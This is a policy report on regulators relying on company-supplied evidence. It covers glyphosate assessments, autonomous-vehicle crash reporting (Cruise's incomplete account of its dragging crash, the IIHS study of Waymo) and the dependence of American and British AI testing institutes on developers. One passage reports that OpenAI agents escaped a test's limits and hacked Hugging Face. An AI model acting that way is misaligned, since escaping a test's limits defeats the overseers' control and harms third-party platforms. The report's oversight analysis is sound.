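The European Union has approved glyphosate until 15 December 2033, subject to conditions, according to EFSA. In June 2025 the European Commission asked EFSA and ECHA to evaluate a new study from the Ramazzini Institute in Italy, which suggested that glyphosate causes cancer even at doses that European regulators consider safe. ECHA examined the study and stood by its 2022 decision, Henderson reported in September 2026 in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*.

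In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Bayer, which now owns Monsanto. *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht* (Maurin, 2026) reports that the case concerned legal authority, not the risk of cancer. In September, the EPA and the health department expanded their scientific review of glyphosate, according to *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety* (Gillam, 2026).

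On 20 November a federal research body, the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, published three volumes that link glyphosate to cancer. *Glifosato, un istituto federale degli Stati Uniti ne conferma la cancerogenicità* (Barolini, 2026) reports that a Missouri judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement of thousands of claims over Roundup the same day. The institute's findings contradict the EPA's long-held position, but *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) argues that they contain no new data and that the existing data hardly support a link. The findings also come from a sponsor with a known view, since the institute belongs to the department of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long argued that glyphosate is dangerous and has directed large sums to research on it.

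## Autonomous vehicle reports built on operators' records and advice

When BfR copied company text about glyphosate, its staff could still read the studies behind it, but officials who oversee self-driving cars often have no comparable source material to check. The operator's computers record what a car did, the operator's staff decide which events they must report, and the same staff write the description that officials read. In the United States, most of these reports go to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) or to the federal regulator, NHTSA.

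### What operators file

For about a decade, the best-known figures on autonomous vehicles came from California, where each company testing them had to report its disengagements and miles driven every year. A test driver's takeover counted as a disengagement only if the driver had to take control immediately to keep the car operating safely.

California has since replaced this report. Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, a state laboratory, compared several governments' rules in slides for the Autonomous Driving Workgroup's *August 20, 2026 @ 3 pm VIRTUAL Meeting* (2026). Under California's amended rules, operators must report both hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more and system failures that affect how the car drives. Braking counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second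 squared for at least half a second. Operators still report takeovers monthly when a car needed a test driver, a remote worker or somebody else to proceed.

| | NHTSA | California | Pennsylvania | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes to report | Deaths, hospital-treated injuries, vulnerable road users struck, airbags, tow-aways; other property damage | Any collision on a public road with damage, injury or death | Injury, death or tow-away damage | Standard crash reports |
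| Deadline | One to five days for serious crashes, monthly for others | 10 days | Six hours, with a follow-up within 24 | Standard |
| Miles driven | None | Yes | Twice a year, by road type and postal area | None, only ride-hailing trips and revenue |
| Events short of a crash | None | System failures and hard braking | Draft rule on remote operation and on work and school zones | None |
| Public access | Dataset with redactions | Individual reports and annual data, company by company | None | None |

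NHTSA's crash reporting order applies nationwide, but the public sees only part of what operators file. The published dates are approximate, the vehicle identification numbers are incomplete, and NHTSA can withhold the precise location as personal information. Companies can also keep the crash description, the software version and the conditions the system was designed for from the public as confidential business information. Without an exact date and place, outsiders will struggle to match a crash to a police report, and if the software version is withheld, they can't tell whether an update fixed a fault or introduced one.

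State rules vary widely. Texas began enforcing its authorisation rules only on 28 May 2026, and the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, told state senators in *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026) that three months was too short to judge them. Virginia has no specific law on self-driving vehicles, and the District of Columbia allows only testing.

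### Why disengagements per mile cannot rank companies

Under California's rule, a disengagement counted if safe operation required the driver to take over, and each company judged that for itself. Newspapers used these counts to rank companies by miles driven in the state per disengagement. In its first report, at the end of 2015, Google listed 69 takeovers that test drivers had made for safety over about 424,000 miles. It left out many thousands of switches out of self-driving mode that it considered routine. Google also replayed events in a simulator and estimated that the car would have hit something in 13 cases. A reader could therefore have concluded that the car needed a driver to take over 13 times, 69 times or thousands of times, depending on the definition.

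Companies also choose where to drive. Suppose two companies use identical software that needs a takeover once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 20,000 miles on a motorway. Each drives 100,000 miles. The first does 90% of its driving in the city and records about 90 disengagements, or one every 1,100 miles. The second does 90% on the motorway and records about 15, or one every 6,900 miles. The second company looks about six times better. If it also reports only one takeover in ten, because it judges the rest precautionary, it looks about 60 times better.

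The operator is much like the researcher in the sample-selection models, except that officials do not know how many events it had to choose from. A ranking also gives companies a reason to tell test drivers to wait a little longer before intervening, which could cause the crashes the drivers are there to prevent. Once a company removes the driver, nobody is at the wheel to take over, so officials learn little from the count about the cars that most need watching.

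California's new braking rule leaves less to the company's judgment, because a sensor can measure deceleration. But it still doesn't account for location, and cars brake hard more often on city streets than in quiet suburbs. Goodall also warned that the rule might encourage companies to make cars that don't brake when they should. Near misses might be more informative, but he found no jurisdiction that required companies to report them and no obvious definition of a near miss.

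### What Cruise told regulators in October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. According to Goodall's slides for the Autonomous Driving Workgroup's *April 24, 2026 Meeting* (2026), the car was supposed to notify a remote assistant but apparently moved without authorisation.

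Cruise staff met the DMV, NHTSA and other authorities the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video its officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the recording and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video.

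Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published its report in January 2024. The lawyers found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. Staff had meant to play the whole video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. In some meetings a poor internet connection probably made the video hard to see, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive them.

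That last finding came from a firm Cruise was paying. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of the company's written account. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first crash report to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It had already accepted penalties of $1.5 million from NHTSA and $112,500 from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services.

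These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. It stopped driverless operations across the country within days, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The case comes close to a direct test of whether the source of the evidence changed the conclusion. The DMV let Cruise keep operating after the first meeting, then suspended it 11 days after receiving the full recording. As with the missing pesticide studies, officials discovered the gap because two authorities compared what a company had given them. The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, so a rule on what to record would not have helped. The DMV needed the full recording, and needed to know that the version it had was incomplete.

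### An outside study of Waymo's crashes

Crash counts are harder to distort than disengagement counts, but they mean little without the miles driven. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by motor insurers, published the most thorough outside comparison, *Rise of the Machines*, by Eric Teoh and two co-authors. It compares about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without anyone at the wheel with about 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

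According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, most of the work went into making the two sets of crashes comparable. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. IIHS estimates that around half of crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Until NHTSA amended its order in 2025, operators had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. A raw count would therefore have made the driverless cars look much worse than they were.

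The researchers began with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to NHTSA. They removed hundreds of duplicate records, then excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A crash that set off an airbag always counted, while one in which somebody complained of pain but walked away did not. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 159 passed this test. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, including 64 in which the car had no driver.

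| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |

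The Austin figures, which Goodall also showed the Autonomous Driving Workgroup, are based on only about two crashes, so the true crash rate there could be far lower or far higher than that of human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was only 35% for all police-reportable crashes but 76% for injury crashes, and the injury figure was close to those for Phoenix and Los Angeles. The gap may exist because drivers in San Francisco report fewer of their minor crashes, which would make the human record look better than it is.

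The researchers used judgment in sorting the crashes, but only fairly large errors would overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had roughly 200 police-reportable crashes over the same distance instead of 64, so the researchers would have had to wrongly discard more than 100 driverless Waymo crashes to erase the difference. Some of their choices may have worked against Waymo, since people often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

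The injury figure needs more caution because it does not measure the quality of the driving alone. A car with no driver has one fewer person to hurt, and it often travels empty. Waymo's cars are also fairly new, and according to Goodall's slides, late-model vehicles have injury crashes at about a third of the usual rate because of their safety features. If that ratio applied to the whole human comparison group, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 81% to about 43%. This is a rough upper estimate of the correction, because many people in these cities drive new cars too.

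### What still came from the operator

The IIHS study depended on Waymo for its driverless mileage, which the company volunteered and no federal rule requires, and for the crash reports that the researchers sorted, which Waymo's staff had written. Overstating the mileage would have lowered the crash rate, but to produce the whole 68% difference, Waymo would have had to claim 50 million miles after driving only about 16 million. California requires its own mileage reports, which gives officials some check on the figures for the two Californian cities.

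Missing or misleading crash reports are a more realistic worry after the Cruise case. A company risks penalties if it hides a crash, and the other driver, the police or an insurer may know about it anyway. A slanted description is easier to get away with, and could make a police-reportable crash look minor. There is no evidence that Waymo did this.

Waymo's figures are close to those of IIHS. In *Written Testimony* (2026) to a US Senate committee, Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said its cars had five times fewer injury crashes (an 80% reduction) than human drivers on the same kinds of road. He also claimed ten times fewer serious-injury crashes and twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By then the cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. An earlier study by Waymo researchers, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles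 and broke the results down by type of crash.

The outside analysis supported Waymo's estimate with an almost identical injury figure, although the pesticide comparisons might have suggested that the estimate would shrink when somebody else did the analysis. The agreement is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a flattering definition of a crash or an unfair human benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the underlying records are accurate, because both analyses relied on the company's mileage and crash reports.

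Insurance claims are a partly separate source, since the other party to a crash usually has a reason to file one. Peña cited a study that Waymo carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which estimated 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over Waymo's first 25 million driverless miles. Waymo helped produce the study, so it was not an independent test. He also cited an audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's safety case, its structured argument that the cars are safe enough, followed industry standards. Such an audit assesses the company's process and does not count crashes.

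### Why IIHS thinks the reporting system is inadequate

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the data and Zoox had 10, but IIHS had no mileage for either company, so it could not tell whether their cars were dangerous. Their failure to disclose mileage is at most weak evidence of bad driving. By the unravelling argument, an assessor might suspect that they had worse records than Waymo, but they may also have wanted to keep rivals from learning the size of their operations.

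David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the driverless cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". NHTSA designed its order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and researchers have to clean the reports by hand before comparing anything. That was feasible for 736 crashes but would be much harder with many more companies and cities, and a decline in one company's safety could go unnoticed for a long time.

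Waymo wants Congress to create a national repository of crashes and miles. This serves Waymo's interests, since an operator with good results gains when its rivals have to publish theirs, but it would also fill the main gap that IIHS identified. *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, welcomes the study and argues that the public should judge driverless cars on consistent data from millions of miles rather than on a single viral video. That advice is sound for Waymo, but no such data exist for most other operators.

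Some hazards hardly appear in crash rates. The April slides for the Autonomous Driving Workgroup list federal investigations of Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. They also list a 2025 power cut in San Francisco that left Waymo cars stuck at intersections because too few remote assistants were available. The company had about 70 assistants on each shift. The slides also cite a count of 55 incidents before August 2023 in which self-driving cars obstructed fire and rescue work in the city. Firefighters can record such events without the operator's help, so their records usefully supplement company data.

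### The District of Columbia's report

Governments that have not yet written their rules also rely on operators for advice. The District of Columbia's transport department hired consultants led by the engineering firm Kimley-Horn to survey the field. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in April 2026. Its six named authors came from Kimley-Horn and three smaller firms. The city paid for the work, and a disclaimer makes the authors responsible for its accuracy and separates their views from official policy.

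The consultants reviewed published literature and existing rules, and interviewed cities, states and operators. They did most of this work in 2024 and early 2025, well before the IIHS study. They describe safety performance as "uneven" across operators and argue that self-driving vehicles pose different risks from conventional ones, so governments need more than existing traffic law. They consider data reporting central to proper oversight. Several operators were testing in the District at the time and hoped to start commercial services there.

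Buckley and colleagues left recommendations to a later report, and they had no committee whose members could vote or dissent. The operators' interviews may have influenced which problems the consultants emphasised, but the report contains no policy choice that anyone could trace to the interviews. A company hoping for light regulation would not have chosen the report's call for stringent safety standards and consistent reporting.

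### Virginia's work group

Virginia's legislature set up its work group in 2025 to draft a law. The members were three state senators, five delegates, and officials from the state police and the transport and motor vehicles departments. No company had a seat, but operators attended as stakeholders, along with technology associations, unions, hauliers, airports, local governments and trial lawyers, according to minutes in the papers for the Autonomous Driving Workgroup's *May 22, 2026 Meeting* (2026). State agencies and Virginia Tech's transport institute prepared most of the material, and a consultancy, Knowledge Advisory Group, studied the effects on jobs.

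Goodall provided the group's safety evidence and emphasized independent evaluations. He told members in April that nobody definitively knew whether automated systems were safer than comparable human drivers. He repeated this in August but added that a good system in the right circumstances was probably much safer. He included both the new IIHS figures and Waymo's own study, so members could see which results came from the company.

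The Autonomous Driving Workgroup's *July 24, 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) state that "[d]ata necessarily comes from the AV companies." When someone asked whether companies could manipulate a pilot's results and whether anyone audited them, industry representatives answered that real roads are so varied that mileage is a better guide to performance than any particular test, and that NHTSA can audit companies and is willing to do so. Neither answer would give Virginia its own way to check the data.

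The same representatives opposed comparing their cars with an unimpaired human driver, calling that standard subjective. They also called California's mileage thresholds for testing arbitrary. Goodall kept the standard in his August presentation and supported it with a study of filmed driving, in which sober, attentive and non-aggressive drivers crashed 33% less than average. He also calculated how many miles a company's cars would need to drive to show that they met the standard.

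The national rate of crashes with injuries or deaths is about 95 per 100 million miles, so a careful driver would have about 64. A company whose cars carried passengers for 5.8 million miles without such a crash would have strong evidence that it was safer than a careful driver. At the careful driver's rate, its fleet would expect 3.7 crashes over that distance, with only about a 2.5% chance of none. To show that it was five times safer than the average driver, the company would need 19.4 million miles without an injury crash. Goodall marked these figures as unofficial, but they are grounds for rejecting the complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary.

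Under his staff recommendations, Virginia would collect much the same data as California, add Pennsylvania's breakdown by road type and area, and require unredacted copies of the reports that companies send to NHTSA. This was more than the industry wanted. In July, its representatives had expressed concern about any state requirements that went beyond NHTSA's.

On 28 August the group voted to recommend a phased pilot for commercial operators under the motor vehicles department, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026). Uber, Tesla, the industry's trade association, the Teamsters union and a transit workers' union commented at the meeting. Delegate Briana Sewell objected that the vote did not deal with workers, and Delegate Jackie Hope Glass wanted a dedicated fund for them. The final report was due on 1 November,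 but as of 24 November Arlington County was still waiting for its public release.

### Minnesota's advisory council

The Minnesota Governor's Council on Connected and Automated Vehicles' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) instead recommends letting fully automated vehicles operate without a driver once the company has a permit, insurance and a plan for emergency services. Companies would certify their own vehicles as safe. The state could later suspend or revoke the permit of a company that endangered the public.

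The council had 15 members, including the state's transport commissioner, a Teamsters representative, a transit agency, the city of Minneapolis and a disability advocate. No robotaxi company was a member, but several members had a business interest in the technology. The vehicle maker Polaris was testing automated farm vehicles, and The PLUM Catalyst was working on a self-driving shuttle project in Grand Rapids. The state transport department wrote the annual report with support from a University of Minnesota centre whose director sat on the council.

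Operators took part mainly through interviews and events. State staff interviewed more than 50 stakeholders, including developers, insurers, unions and tribal nations. A Waymo policy manager spoke on the opening panel of the council's September 2025 summit. The panel's summary includes the unsourced claim that "data show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers". Participants in a later discussion mentioned early data from Waymo. The summary's claim is too broad, because evidence about Waymo cannot show that all automated vehicles are safe, and IIHS had not yet published its study.

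The council was also unusually direct about industry's influence on its reasoning. It rejected testing benchmarks and a phased approach partly because many companies had said they would not deploy vehicles in states that required one. It gave a similar reason for limiting the powers of local governments. The council also argued that operators already test thoroughly, and that all of them benefit when each operates safely. But a shared interest in safety does not always determine what one company does, as Cruise showed when it damaged public trust in the whole industry.

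Members rated each recommendation out of 5. The proposal for full operation scored 4.3 and self-certification scored 4.5. Several members called self-certification less than ideal and accepted it only until federal standards were in place. Hannah Alstead of the Teamsters dissented. She wanted a human behind the wheel, thought the plan favoured business interests and objected to leaving the state without safety rules of its own. The report includes her objections beside the recommendations.

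The council proposed that operators report crashes to the state in line with NHTSA's order. That order does not collect mileage, and the council did not ask for it separately. Minnesota would know how many crashes a company had reported but could not calculate how often its cars crashed. It would have to ask the company for its mileage, as IIHS did with Waymo.

### Whether industry's role explains the different conclusions

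Industry representatives were present throughout Virginia's process, so their involvement alone cannot explain why Minnesota chose self-certification and Virginia chose a phased pilot. The companies' influence is easiest to trace in Minnesota, where the council gave their refusal to enter states with phased programs as a reason for self-certification. They influenced the debate more by saying they would stay out if the state asked for more safety data than by supplying such data.

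Even there, the council might have made the same recommendation without them. It began the year aiming to open a path for driverless vehicles, noted that very few states still used a phased approach, and said that Minnesota lacked the staff to verify vehicles itself. Virginia's group consisted mostly of elected lawmakers, met several months later, and had a state researcher who separated company evidence from independent evidence. Any of these differences could have affected its conclusions.

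The council could have checked the companies' warning against the experience of California, which has long required operators to obtain separate permits, first for testing and then for deployment. Waymo drove about 21 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles during the IIHS study period. California is a much larger market with far milder winters, so a company might accept conditions there that it would refuse in Minnesota. But Waymo began testing in Minnesota before the state had any autonomous vehicle law.

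## AI testing institutes that depend on agreements with developers

Neither Britain's AISI nor its American counterpart can compel a company to share an unreleased model, so they have to ask developers for access. Insurance researchers similarly needed Waymo to volunteer its mileage before they could calculate its crash rate, but government AI testers need the product itself.

Events in 2026 showed that testers depend on others in three ways. They depend on a developer's consent when the company can legally refuse them a model. Even with the model, they depend on the company when they need to know how it trained the model, what its own tests found or what went wrong during those tests. They also depend on political superiors, who set their budget, choose their head and decide whether the public sees their findings. A law compelling developers to provide access would not help testers whose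 own government had told them not to publish.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Body | CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026 | AISI, founded in November 2023 |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Developers that share models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others |
| Legal power to obtain a model | None | None |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Acting director | Two directors |
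| Public reports | Halted in June 2026 | Continuing |

The British budget is an estimate from the ratio that ABC News gives.

### The American agreements

The Biden administration's US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. The agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every leading developer.

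The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its terms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By the time the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had renegotiated its earlier ones to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The Miami Herald, citing Politico, identified the earlier agreements as the 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. A new administration could therefore reopen the terms without a change in the law, and presumably a company could too.

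The administration did not disclose the detailed terms. According to NIST's announcement, the centre evaluates models before release, assesses them again afterwards and carries out research with the companies. The agreements also support information sharing, which NIST expects to lead to "voluntary product improvements". NIST mentions no duty for the companies to fix a flaw or postpone a release.

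The government probably knows more than the developer about some dangers. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and a taskforce brings in experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. A nuclear weapons specialist may recognise a dangerous answer that the developer's own staff would miss. The testers therefore need the developer's knowledge more to understand the model than the harm it could do.

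### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's hacking abilities and determines whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can submit such a model for a voluntary 30-day review before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly proposed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

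The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define "covered" too narrowly or if the review is too short. Officials also cannot run a benchmark on a model they don't have. Unless they already have access under another agreement, they need the developer to tell them that a new model might qualify before they can ask for consent.

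Keeping benchmarks secret prevents developers from training their models to do well on the questions. But outside researchers then cannot judge whether the questions are hard enough or whether officials have set a sensible threshold. Developers may not learn much either, because the order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) points out.

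Companies that refuse to take part may face consequences even though testing is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Gizmodo reports that, in a separate dispute, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Other developers will have noticed both decisions and may be less likely to refuse testing, but this pressure comes from the White House and the Pentagon, and the testers cannot apply it themselves.

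CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. Without the text, the public could not tell which models the framework covered, what a developer had to provide or what would happen after a bad result.

### Political control of the US centre

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the centre would probably continue to test models and work with other agencies.

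The directive came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities might help attackers choose their tools. But the concern is a weaker reason to stop publishing altogether, because the centre could leave out the dangerous details.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research where possible. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe products. Both evaluations cited in his letter are of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download, so the centre needed no agreement to test them and could not lose access by criticising them. The halt therefore affected even work that did not depend on a developer's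 consent.

CAISI's political superiors decided on the halt, and the available reports do not suggest that American developers asked for it. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier. Some administration officials reportedly thought the executive order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

The centre's leadership was also unstable. ABC News reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department gave no reason for his departure and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A centre with a temporary head is poorly placed to resist instructions from the White House.

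On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the official term "artificial intelligence" with his preferred term, "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the centre became CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, so White House involvement probably began before the halt.

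On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House official had already told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department were a reason to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House. Some people think the change could bring the centre more prominence and money.

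The two news reports show that the centre's superiors have the opportunity to alter its findings, and the halt in June shows that they were willing to control what it published. Neither report describes the White House altering a finding.

Developers can also try to influence the testers' superiors. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force is to carry out an accord with six developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep to the accord, according to ABC News.

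A company with allies in the White House would not need to threaten to cut off the testers' access. But the administration has not always accommodated developers. It made Anthropic suspend a model, and on 9 October its new task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### Britain's agreements and joint research

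AISI has far more money than the American centre but no more power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no statutory powers for model access, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to stop dangerous activity.

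The AI Security Institute (AISI) does research with some of the companies it tests. It says that it works with developers to influence how they build AI, and it has expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum of understanding. Such memorandums usually record what the parties intend to do but aren't legally binding. Joint research lets AISI's staff learn from people who know the models well, and safety methods developed jointly may reach products sooner.

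It also makes Google DeepMind both a research partner and a subject of testing. A scientist who has spent a year on a paper with its staff may find it awkward to write a damaging evaluation of the company's model. This tie would remain even if a law guaranteed access.

AISI depends less on developers for its testing methods. It wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it publicly. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. With its own software and technical staff, AISI can design its own tests instead of relying on the developer's. It still has to get the model, and much of the information about how it was made, from the developer.

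In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and how confident the government was that developers' own safety tests were good enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The company's knowledge matters in such cases because an agreement to test models shortly before release would not necessarily give AISI information about the company's earlier experiments.

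### The White House request of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to Cairncross's office and reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision.

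Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted somewhat longer, since the companies had launched the three models before Politico wrote about the request. The reversal also came too late for AISI to test those models before release.

A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A government has understandable security reasons to want to examine powerful domestic technology before foreign officials do. In principle, the policy only delayed British testing. But if the American review lasts until the launch, Britain can't test the model before its release.

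The White House has no authority over AISI. AISI lost access because it depended on the consent of two companies, which had strong reasons to do what their own government asked. In practice, AISI may need the consent of both the developer and the US government. A British law compelling access would have strengthened AISI's position but might not have settled the dispute, because the companies would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

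The request also prevented the unravelling that might have let AISI learn something from the companies' refusal, because both companies had a reason to withhold their models that was unrelated to how safe the models were. A developer with an alarming model could have given the same reason, and AISI could not have told the two cases apart.

### What early access is worth

Supporters of voluntary agreements can point to the dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI's tests before release have identified, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the responsible department's annual report. If the developer fixes a flaw before launch, users never face it and attackers have no chance to find it before testers do. Cooperation may also be faster than legal compulsion, since a company that expects a court case has little reason to answer questions quickly or volunteer extra help.

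The count of vulnerabilities comes from the government that runs AISI, and the count alone does not show how serious they were or how many the companies fixed. It is good evidence that early testing finds problems, but weaker evidence that the arrangement makes released models much safer.

AISI's research on open models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of what it would lose without the agreements. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Without agreements, AISI could therefore still study comparable abilities in open models, but several months late. It would also lose the chance to find flaws in each company's own safeguards before launch, because it cannot find those by testing another developer's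 model.

A few months' warning may be very useful when attackers adopt new models quickly. Because early access is valuable, an institute also has a reason to protect its access.

### Why an honest institute might be mild

An institute might soften its findings even if its staff care only about public safety. Suppose it expects to test 20 more models from one company, and each test leads to fixes that prevent one unit of harm. It also has a damaging result about the company's latest model, and publishing that result would prevent three units of harm. If publishing makes the company 20 percentage points more likely to stop cooperating for good, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20, or four units, so the institute prevents more harm by withholding the result.

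If the institute expected to test only ten more models, the expected loss would be two units and it should publish. The temptation not to publish is therefore greatest when cooperation is most useful. Early access does prevent harm, as supporters say, but that benefit also gives the developer leverage over the institute.

The institute could tell the company about the flaw privately, and this would often be enough. But if the company won't fix it, or if the institute finds that the model is too dangerous to release, a private warning leaves the decision with the company, and the institute has no power to delay the launch.

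The risk of criticizing a developer depends on whether it would withdraw from the agreement. A developer that cut off AISI after a critical report would lose free testing by government specialists, look as if it had something to hide, and might prompt Parliament to legislate. These consequences probably make open retaliation unlikely. But a company has safer ways to show displeasure, such as providing the next model a week late or answering fewer questions, and an institute that wants a good relationship may try to avoid provoking even these responses.

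AI testers cannot threaten to investigate on their own until a system has launched, unlike the regulator in Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture. A legal right of access would strengthen their position even if they seldom used it.

Since June the American centre has reported only inside government, where a harsh finding embarrasses a developer much less than it would in public. Its staff may therefore write more frankly, but nobody outside government can check whether they do, or whether their superiors act on what they write.

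### Looking for a softened conclusion

None of these events shows an institute softening a conclusion to keep its access. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld models from AISI at the White House's request, and the reports do not link this to an unwelcome finding. In the American case, officials stopped publication altogether rather than toning down a particular result to please a developer.

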